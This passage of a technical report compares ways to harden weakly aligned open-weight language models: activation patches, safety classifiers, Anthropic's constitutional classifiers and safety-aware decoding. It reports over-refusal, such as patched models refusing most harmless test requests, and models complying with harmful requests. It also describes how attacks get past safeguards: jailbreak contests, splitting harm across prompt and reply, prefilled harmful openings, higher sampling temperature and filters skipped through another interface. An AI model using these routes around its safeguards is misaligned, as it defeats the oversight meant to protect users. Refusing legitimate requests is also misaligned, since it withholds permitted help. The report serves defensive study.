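- **Safety** is 100 × (1 − attack success rate), averaged over five sets of harmful requests.
- **Cyber** uses the same formula for five sets of hacking requests.
- **Excess** is 100 × (1 − share of harmless requests refused), averaged over three sets that test over-refusal.
- **General** is the average accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

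The overall score is the unweighted average of the four scores, so a five-point gain in safety and a five-point loss on over-refusal cancel out. A company whose assistant can access payment systems might not want to weigh safety and over-refusal equally.

The audit showed that fine-tuning doesn't always make models less safe. On average, the Llama-3.2-1B models scored 4.9 points below their parent on safety, but the Qwen3-1.7B models scored 0.7 points above theirs. The Qwen models' main problem was over-refusal, on which they had lost 20.1 points, so a patch that strengthens refusal is poorly suited to them.

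A model's description was also a poor guide to its safety. One Llama model, trained on a content-safety dataset, scored 14.2 points below the parent on safety. Another, whose developer had removed its refusals, scored only 1.9 points below. All models received the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have helped the second one. A deployer with a different instruction could get different results.

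### What SDA gained and cost

The table gives each family's average score before and after the patch, with the parent's score in brackets.

| Family | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 (55.8) | 56.1 → 59.1 (61.0) | 30.0 → 27.9 (27.4) | 7.3 → 7.3 (16.9) | 36.1 → 38.4 (40.2) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 (64.0) | 60.1 → 69.0 (62.3) | 26.3 → 24.4 (46.4) | 22.0 → 22.6 (31.2) | 43.3 → 46.1 (51.0) |
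| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 (64.6) | 66.6 → 70.5 (74.9) | 31.3 → 26.9 (35.1) | 23.1 → 24.7 (36.5) | 46.7 → 47.3 (52.8) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 (55.0) | 66.6 → 69.6 (66.5) | 41.1 → 33.5 (44.6) | 43.0 → 40.5 (51.4) | 50.8 → 50.5 (54.4) |

The Llama-3.2-1B models gained 8.5 points on safety and ended up above their parent. But their score of 59.3 means that about 41% of harmful requests still succeeded, so a model can beat its parent and still be unsafe to ship. The general scores for this family are almost useless for detecting lost abilities, because even the parent scored only 16.9.

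The trade-off was worse at 27 billion parameters, where a loss of ability would show. Safety rose by 5.6 points, but the over-refusal score fell by 7.6, as the average model went from refusing about 59% of the harmless test requests to about 67%. These requests are harder than Alpaca's because many sound dangerous. General ability also fell by 2.5 points, and the overall score fell slightly.

The patch made some models worse, which the averages don't show. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, the overall score fell for three of the eight models, by 1.8 points for Vikhr-Instruct, 1.1 for CyberXP and 2.0 for a coding model. Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP had scored higher than their parent before the patch, so there was less to restore. Across all four families, the overall score fell for seven of 20 models. The automated judges often disagreed with one another, so the losses of a point or two are uncertain,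 but a deployer can't assume that the patch will help.

The choice of harmless prompts explains some of the damage. Han and Takahashi found v by subtracting average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. Their harmless set consisted of over-refusal and general-ability tests, so the patch pushes a model away from how it handles such questions. When they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, Vikhr-Instruct's change on over-refusal went from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.2, and its overall score rose by 0.5. A Qwen model trained on harmful conversations improved in the same way, but its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this on only those two models, which they chose because the first patch had worked poorly on them.

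A stronger version of the patch used one direction for every layer at full strength. It raised the Qwen3-1.7B models' cyber score by 26.8 points, but the models then accepted only 4.6% of the harmless test requests.

The results provide little evidence about brittle refusals. The safety benchmarks include 1,400 ready-made jailbreak prompts, but Han and Takahashi ran no attacks optimised against the patched models and make no claim that SDA would resist them. They also used about 60% of each benchmark to find the directions and tested on the other 40%, so results could be worse on requests written differently from those in the benchmarks.

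### SafetyLock and RESTA under the same test

Two methods from 2024 also carry safety from a parent model to its fine-tuned versions. SafetyLock, introduced in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), selects the attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) whose activations best distinguish safe from unsafe answers, 24 of them in Llama-3-8B. It then pushes the activations in each selected head towards safe answers, either during use or through a permanent edit. The push is the same for every request, as in plain steering.

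RESTA, from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, works with whole models. The researchers made an unsafe copy of the parent and subtracted its weights from the parent's to get a safety vector δ. For a fine-tuned model with weights θ, the repaired weights are

θ′ = θ + γδ,

with γ = 0.5. This involves no training of the fine-tuned model, but someone has to train the unsafe copy once, and δ can be as large as the model itself.

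Both methods did well in their own papers. After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless instructions, 43% of a set of harmful requests succeeded. SafetyLock cut this to 0.2%, while the share of Alpaca instructions that got a normal reply fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. When fine-tuned models were also attacked with GCG, SafetyLock cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 10%. RESTA cut fine-tuned Llama 2 models' harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% when the fine-tuning had trained a small set of extra weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% when it had trained all the model's weights.

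RESTA's safety vector was less effective outside English. In the first group of models, the share of harmful answers to one set of English questions fell from 34% to 13%, but on the Chinese version it fell only from 55% to 38%. The travel company would have to test a patch in every language its guests use.

Han and Takahashi ran SafetyLock, RESTA and SDA on the eight Llama-3.2-1B models:

| Method | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Overall |
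|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SDA did best on safety and RESTA on over-refusal, with the same overall score. SafetyLock improved safety about as much as RESTA, but the models then refused about 84% of the harmless test requests, up from 70%. Its original paper had found almost no loss on harmless instructions. The different test questions probably explain more of this gap than the smaller models or Han and Takahashi's use of one fixed strength for all of them. Zhu's team had used Alpaca, which is also the only test set with a published false-refusal figure for SPECTRA. SPECTRA pushes more selectively than SafetyLock, so it may well do better on harder questions, but the 0.2-point figure on Alpaca can't show this.

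A deployer could reasonably choose between SDA and RESTA on practical grounds. SDA's patch is small and easy to remove, and it doesn't require making an unsafe model. RESTA is the better choice if the assistant already refuses too many harmless requests.

### The need for an aligned relative

SPECTRA, SDA, SafetyLock and RESTA all need a safety-trained model with the same architecture as the model being repaired. The matrices must have matching sizes, and a direction must have a similar meaning in both models. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal directions of a Llama and a Qwen model and found a cosine similarity of about −0.05, so the two were practically unrelated. A company with a weak Qwen model therefore can't expect a Llama patch to help.

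The safety-trained relative doesn't have to be the parent of the model being patched. Han and Takahashi's Llama group included the base model from which Meta had made the safety-trained version, and the patch raised the base model's overall score by 6.1 points. Two of the fine-tuned models differed from the safety-trained version by almost exactly as much as the base did, so their developers had probably started from the base too. The one trained on safety data gained 6.5 points, while the coding model lost 2.0. A patch can therefore add refusals that a model never had, but not reliably.

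Similar refusal directions don't guarantee a good result either. The safety-data model gained more than any other model in the study, even though its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the safety-trained version's. A Qwen coding model with a similarity of 0.97 gained 0.1 points. Comparing directions takes minutes, but the deployer still has to run the full tests.

A deployer without a related model could fall back on ROSI, which finds the safety direction in the weak model itself. Abu Shairah and colleagues report that ROSI restored refusals in Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety. That is more encouraging than Siu's results with steering on similar models. But in SPECTRA's comparison on the medical Llama model, the parent's direction did much better, so a deployer that can get the parent model should use its direction.

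For many of the models that companies now deploy, it is hard to find a related model whose refusals are worth copying. M3.1 Flash already lacked many refusals when MiniMax released it, so unless MiniMax has published a safer model with the same architecture, deployers have no better refusal direction to copy. A company that fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro could copy from the original, but the original's refusals are brittle, so the patched model's could easily be brittle too.

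## Classifiers around a hosted open-weight model

A deployer can also leave a model's weights and activations alone and check the text that goes in and comes out. Microsoft does this with DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that it hosts on Azure. Unlike the R1 that Microsoft retrained, this model keeps DeepSeek's own weights. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page describes R1 as "less aligned than other models", meaning it seems to have had less safety training. Microsoft warns that the model has a higher risk of producing harmful content and scores low on safety and jailbreak tests. It recommends using the model with Azure AI Content Safety, a set of safety classifiers, and advises customers to test their own products too.

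### One request on Azure

Suppose the travel company builds its assistant on this model and a guest sends a message. Azure's classifiers rate the prompt for four kinds of harm: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Each rating is safe, low, medium or high, and by default Microsoft blocks anything rated medium or high. Another classifier checks for jailbreaks. If the prompt fails a check, the company's software receives an error instead of a reply.

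If the prompt passes, the model begins its reply. Azure holds the text in a buffer, checks it a chunk at a time and releases each chunk that passes. When a chunk fails, Azure ends the reply and sends the company's software a code indicating that the filter stopped it. The guest may already have read the earlier chunks, and the company still pays for the tokens that the model generated.

Buffering makes the reply arrive in bursts. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guide, written for the GPT models on Azure, describes a faster mode that shows each token immediately while the classifiers run in parallel. The warning then comes within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A complete scam message can fit in that space, so the company's software would have to delete text the guest had already seen. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice on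 Amazon's cloud service. By default, both services check text before showing it.

A deployer can also have Azure label text without blocking it. The travel company could use such a label to pass a conversation to staff. Microsoft also suggests hiding R1's chain of thought from users, because it may be more harmful than the final answer.

These default filters would probably not solve the travel company's original problem. A message that tricks a guest into giving up a card number isn't hateful, violent, sexual or about self-harm, and a plain request for such a message isn't a jailbreak. Microsoft's full list of risks also includes personal data and copied text, but not fraud or hacking, so the company would have to add its own classifier. It should also check its settings, because a threshold of "low" blocks the most text, but Microsoft's table labels it "least restrictive", apparently by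 mistake.

An assistant that can take actions needs more checks. In Arena's test, models sometimes acted before they refused, so a filter on the final reply would have come too late. Microsoft offers checks on the commands an agent sends to its tools and on what the tools return, but these are still in preview and work only for agents built with Microsoft's service. The checks set for an agent replace those set for its model, so if the travel company set strict checks for the model and looser ones for the agent, only the looser ones would apply.

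### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

A safety classifier is usually a language model that someone has fine-tuned to label text. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. The classifier outputs a probability p that the text is harmful, and training reduces the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The classifier estimates the probability p that a text is harmful. The loss for a harmful example is −log p, so training raises p for harmful examples and lowers it for harmless ones. The deployer then chooses a threshold t and blocks any text for which p is at least t.

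Suppose a classifier scores a plain request for a scam message at 0.9, a disguised one at 0.4, and a guest's question about how to spot scams at 0.5. Any threshold low enough to block the disguised request would also block the guest's question, so the company would need a better classifier.

Testers measure the two kinds of error with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. They often combine recall R and precision P in a single score,

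F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard lets the deployer choose between two thresholds. It labels some text as controversial, which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe. In one set of results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the smallest model's F1 scores were 15 to 36 points higher in strict mode. On at least one other test, loose mode did better. The report's averages use the better mode for each test, so they overstate the performance a deployer can expect, because a deployer has to choose one mode without knowing which will do better.

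A deployer can set the threshold by scoring a large sample of ordinary conversations and deciding what share of them the filter may block. With 10,000 conversations and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with a public collection of real conversations.

### Fixed categories or the deployer's own policy

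Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, comes with a fixed list of harms. *TRACE* (2026) lists versions with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, none of which lets deployers add categories. The first version, from 2023, was trained on about 14,000 examples. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model that accepts custom categories, was trained on 2.8 million examples.

A fixed list works immediately and suits a deployer whose concerns it covers. But the travel company may want a rule that no general list contains, such as a ban on writing fake hotel messages requesting payment. It may also want an exception for explaining to guests how these scams work.

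OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the deployer and the text to be judged, then produces a chain of thought and a label. The deployer can change a rule by editing the policy, but has to write the policy first. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another open safety model and compares it with existing ones, tested gpt-oss-safeguard with its own policy because gpt-oss-safeguard has no default.

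OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with other OpenAI models. In one test, the models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The other test, ToxicChat, uses real prompts to a public chatbot.

| Model | All policies right | F1 on ToxicChat |
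|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, not trained as a classifier | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, not trained as a classifier | 32.1% | 75.9% |

The low scores in the first column are consistent with much higher accuracy on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter version does nearly as well as the larger one, and TechInformed reports that it fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

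OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model, and that writing out reasoning for every message takes a lot of time and computing. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some launches. To save time and computing, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should examine.

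PolicyLM-1.7B, which the company Musubi released in October 2026, also reads the deployer's policy, but instead of writing text it scores several categories from 0 to 1 in a single pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe it as fast enough for live chat, whereas models that write out an answer can take seconds per check. Their announcement gives no accuracy figures, so the travel company would have to compare it with slower models on its own examples. It might make sense to run PolicyLM on every message and gpt-oss-safeguard only on the doubtful ones.

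Fixed-category models can be fast too. Wizwand, a website that collects test results, lists 43 milliseconds per check for Llama Guard 4 and 64 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on an older data-centre chip. These figures are secondhand and give only a rough idea of the delay.

The added computation depends mainly on the size of the classifier. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token, so an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads every token once adds about a fifth to the arithmetic. PolicyLM adds about a twentieth. If the main model is much smaller, the classifier could need as much computation as the model itself.

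Classifiers trained on chat can also fail when the text is a record of an agent's actions. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard caught only 15.8% of the unsafe cases in one such test. An ordinary Llama chat model caught 98.3%, but the published scores imply that it also flagged nearly all the safe cases. BraveGuard's own classifier, trained for agents, did better. It classified 67.4% of all cases correctly, but caught only 63.9% of the unsafe ones.

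### Layered filters and rare harms

A deployer can put one classifier on prompts and another on replies, so that a harmful answer has to get past both. If the model complies with a share c of harmful requests and the filters miss shares m₁ and m₂, the share that gets through is

c × m₁ × m₂,

as long as the filters' errors are independent. Suppose the model complies 90% of the time and each filter misses 10%. Then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9% of harmful requests get through. A model with almost no refusals becomes fairly safe against ordinary misuse.

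An attack can undo much of this protection. If it raises both miss rates to 80%, then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 57.6% gets through. Even at the original 0.9%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

The weakest assumption is often that the filters' errors are independent. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. If the second filter missed half of what the first one missed, 4.5% of harmful requests would get through instead of 0.9%. Repairing the model itself can therefore help more than adding another similar filter. In the attack example, retraining the model to comply with 20% of harmful requests instead of 90% would lower the share that gets through from 57.6% to 12.8%.

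False alarms add up as well, and harmful requests are rare on most services. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter blocks about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one, although it classifies about 99% of requests correctly. At Airbnb's reported volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would affect about 800 exchanges daily. Lowering that rate to 0.05% with the same recall would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked in the table from 9,990 to about 500.

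Test scores can hide this problem, because most test sets contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic does. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic. The filter in the table would have a precision of 87% and an F1 score of 0.89 on a test set with that proportion, but a precision of 8% and an F1 score of 0.15 on the service with 0.1% harmful requests.

For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA to test open classifiers on 7,232 prompts. The firm reported recall and the share of safe prompts allowed as well as F1. It recommends that a children's service favour recall and that a consumer chat service favour letting safe messages through. The test covered only prompts, so it did not measure how well the classifiers judge a model's replies.

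### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results from a much larger effort to protect its Claude models. Its researchers started with a "constitution", a list of rules for allowed and disallowed content. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The researchers used Claude to generate prompts and replies of both kinds from these rules, then had them translated and rewritten in many styles, including those of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies, adding harmless queries from a contractor to the training data to limit over-refusal. The tests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

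Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a contest in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power, so the result is weak evidence about a system that a company could afford to run.

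The researchers then built a version that needed less compute and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, some designed to get past classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

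A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. Over a week, 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the system. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a clear universal jailbreak. The attackers benefited from automatic feedback on their progress and from classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. A company running a real service could respond to attacks as they appeared.

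In the first system, one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the reply, so testers could get past both by making each text look harmless on its own. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

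Running classifiers in two stages reduces the compute they need. A lightweight classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. If the first uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the better classifier on everything. The first stage can also have many false alarms, because a flag only leads to a second check, which the user doesn't notice.

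In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. At each token t, it computes

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ contains the activations from all layers, and training sets the vector w and the number b. This resembles the score along a refusal direction, except that training chooses the direction. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't cause a false alarm.

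Cunningham and colleagues also had to handle replies that start harmlessly and become harmful. The training label covers the whole exchange, so an ordinary loss would train the probe to flag the harmless opening. They instead weighted each token's loss in proportion to e raised to the averaged score, so the tokens that already look harmful count most. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without much penalty.

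The probe reuses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. The combination worked better than either part alone, and the probe's errors overlapped with the classifier's less than two ordinary classifiers' errors overlapped with each other.

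Testers tried to get harmful answers to eight questions from each version. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
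| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* without finding a universal jailbreak. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% more computation and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The improvement appears smaller in the paper's table, where the researchers' own version of the older design has a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

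The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than the number of hours suggests. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The large reduction in cost is much more certain.

### What an ordinary deployer can copy

Claude's own refusals stopped only 14% of the generated jailbreaks, so most of the protection came from the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also think the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The same classifiers might therefore protect a model with brittle refusals, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly as well as they protect Claude. But Anthropic fine-tuned its larger classifiers from Claude models, which other companies can't download.

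A deployer can copy the design more easily than the classifiers. It can judge each reply together with its prompt, and use a first check that takes little compute and a second, better one. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can also train a probe, because it has access to the activations. Getting good labelled examples is the hard part, since Anthropic trained its probe on scores from a strong classifier it had already built.

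How well a classifier works also depends on the subject. Few people need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so a filter can be strict about them without bothering many users. But hotels send genuine payment requests every day. A fraud classifier has to separate these from fakes that may use almost the same words, so it will probably produce more false positives and false negatives than Anthropic's classifier did.

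Ordinary deployers also usually can't pay hundreds of people to attack their systems. Adaptive tests of pipelines built from open classifiers are scarce, but expert testers using automated tools found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage system. A deployer should therefore expect determined attackers to get through a weaker system.

A deployer on a small budget could ask the model to check its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies that asks for a safety assessment. The model has already processed the conversation, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

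This could work well for some models with weak refusals, because the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested could usually label harmful prompts as unsafe even when they complied with them. The travel company could use such a label to block a reply before the guest sees it. However, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with another classifier, which makes its own errors. The model also reads the attack before the instruction to assess the conversation, so a jailbreak that affects its answer may also affect its assessment.

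### Switching the filters off

The main objection to external filters is that anyone running the weights can leave them out, so a developer that releases dangerous weights can't make them safe by publishing a classifier alongside them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider filters valuable but "trivial for users with access to the model to disable", so they leave output filters out of their list of safeguards particular to open-weight models.

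The objection is much weaker for a deployer, which controls its own service. A guest using the travel company's assistant can't remove the classifier, because the classifier and the model both run on servers the company controls.

A company that hosts a model can also replace a filter when someone finds a way past it. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier after a jailbreak had led to US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This result covers only one known technique, but Anthropic could apply the fix to every user at once. An open-weight developer can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

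The deployer still has to prevent its staff from accidentally switching off the filters. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before they turn off the harm filters on models it sells directly, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. However, Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* warns that for some hosted models the filters don't run if a customer's software connects through a different interface. A programmer at the travel company could change the connection for an unrelated reason and leave the assistant unprotected while it appeared to work normally. Sending a few known harmful prompts through the live service after every update would reveal this.

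The deployer also loses control of the classifier when the system runs on someone else's servers. If the travel company sold its assistant to hotels as software to run on their own machines, each hotel could remove the classifier, and only the refusals in the weights would remain.

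## Restricting which words the model can produce

Safety classifiers judge text that a model has already written, but a deployer that runs the model on its own server can also intervene as the model picks each token. Shifting the probabilities towards safer answers makes a harmful reply less likely. Allowing only tokens from an approved set can make a harmful reply impossible, though few products can work within a very small set.

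A setting called the temperature, T, changes how the software turns a token's score z(v) into a probability:

p(v) = e^(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ e^(z(u)/T),

where u runs over the vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. Suppose a reply to a harmful request can start only with "I", which leads to a refusal and scores 4, or with "Sure", which scores 1. Greedy decoding always refuses. Sampling refuses 95% of the time at T = 1 but only 82% at T = 2, because a higher temperature evens out the probabilities.

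Deployers raise the temperature to get more varied writing, but this can make the model refuse less often. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. At a temperature of 2, sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that greedy decoding produced. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got a coherent answer at least once in ten tries.

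One remedy starts each reply with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If the opening matches a known refusal phrase and the reply continues as a refusal, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise the software discards the opening and samples a reply as usual. This kept 98.3% of refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other requests, but it can't supply refusals that the model never had.

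### Raising the scores of refusal words

The crudest way to shift probabilities is to add a constant to the scores of certain tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had increased most in Qwen2.5-7B's replies to harmful prompts. Adding 5 to these tokens' scores at every step cut the attack success rate on direct requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they did the same with 50 random tokens, the rate was 35.0%.

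Adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to an unboosted token by about 148. The ten strongest "safety tokens" include "I", "or", "but" and the comma, so a boost this large would probably ruin ordinary answers too, but the experiment has no results for harmless requests. The boost may also have turned some harmful answers into nonsense instead of refusals. A usable method has to favour refusal mainly when the request is harmful.

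### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a second model to decide when to favour refusal. They had noticed that when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first token, and greedy decoding therefore chooses it, refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry" usually remain among the top candidates.

The method first makes a safer copy of the model. The researchers wrote 36 harmful requests, had the model answer each one twice, and kept only the answers that GPT-4 recognised as refusals. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights on these examples took under a minute. For the first two tokens of each reply, the software then runs both models and gives token v the value

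P(v) = p(v) + α [q(v) − p(v)],

where p is the original model's probability, q is the copy's and α = 3. It considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and rescales the values to sum to 1. After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

Here is one step with invented probabilities for a jailbroken request:

| First token | Original, p | Safer copy, q | Combined, P |
|---|---|---|---|
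| Sure | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| I | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Here | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both models rank "Sure" first, yet the combination picks "I" because, with α above 1, the formula amplifies the change that safety training made to the copy. A token with a negative value won't be chosen. For a harmless request, the two models' predictions should mostly match, so the difference is small and the reply hardly changes.

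This may explain why the combination worked better than the copy alone. On the chat model Vicuna, one automated attack succeeded 88% of the time against the original, 18% against the copy and 4% against SafeDecoding. The copy was also worse at following general instructions, scoring 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.70 for the original and 6.63 for SafeDecoding. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding lowered the score from 6.38 to 6.07. It made generating each token take 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

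The gains were much smaller on Dolphin, whose developer had trained it not to refuse. The table gives attack success rates before and after SafeDecoding:

| Test | Vicuna | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, AdvBench | 8% → 0% | 90% → 66% |
| Direct requests, HEx-PHI | 17% → 1% | 89% → 51% |
| SAP30 jailbreaks | 83% → 9% | 89% → 65% |
| Template jailbreaks | 40% → 5% | 89% → 44% |
| DeepInception jailbreaks | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

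SafeDecoding made Vicuna's brittle refusals reliable. Dolphin had no refusals to strengthen, so the researchers had to instruct it to refuse before they could collect training examples from it. A deployer with a model like Dolphin would do better to train refusals into it before applying SafeDecoding.

The success rates also make the defense look somewhat better than it is, because the test counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as safe. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 replies began by refusing and then complied. On another model, Guanaco, the success rate of the DeepInception attack fell from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4 still rated the replies' average harm at 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5.

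### Guidance beyond the first tokens

Safety training and SafeDecoding both mainly affect the start of a reply. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker has already started the model's reply with harmful text. When the reply began with ten harmful tokens, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 33.0% of the time without a defence and 33.9% of the time with SafeDecoding.

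Their own method, SSD, cut this to 3.6% by guiding the whole reply. It uses TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had trained to stop even after a harmful opening. TinyLlama drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model checks them in one pass. SSD tracks how many drafted tokens the large model accepts. A low number means the two models' predictions differ, which happens more often on harmful requests. SSD then also allows tokens that only TinyLlama ranks highly.

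Drafting is a standard way to speed up a model, so each token took 71% to 92% of the usual time. On Llama 2, refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 20.0% to 20.8%, compared with 28.4% under SafeDecoding. However, the larger Llama 2 model's score on school mathematics fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. The method also requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

A deployer can use an existing, well-behaved small chat model instead of training a guide. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), the large model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below 30% or 40%. The small model then supplies one word, and the large model resumes. The small model produced about 10% of the tokens, and running time rose by about 15%. On a general test, large models without instruction training became about as safe as fully trained chat models.

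That test did not measure resistance to jailbreaks. Nudging also relies on the large model being uncertain at the right moments. A model that confidently starts a harmful answer would never trigger nudging, so the method seems better suited to unfinished models than to ones a developer has trained to comply.

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a guide, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whether or not the large model's next-token prediction is uncertain. It combines the two models with SafeDecoding's formula at α = 0.5, which weights them equally, usually for the first six tokens. If the models split text into tokens differently, the software converts each of the guide's likely tokens to text and looks for the same text in the large model's vocabulary. It then tries three openings, has the large model finish each one, and uses a small judge model to pick the safest.

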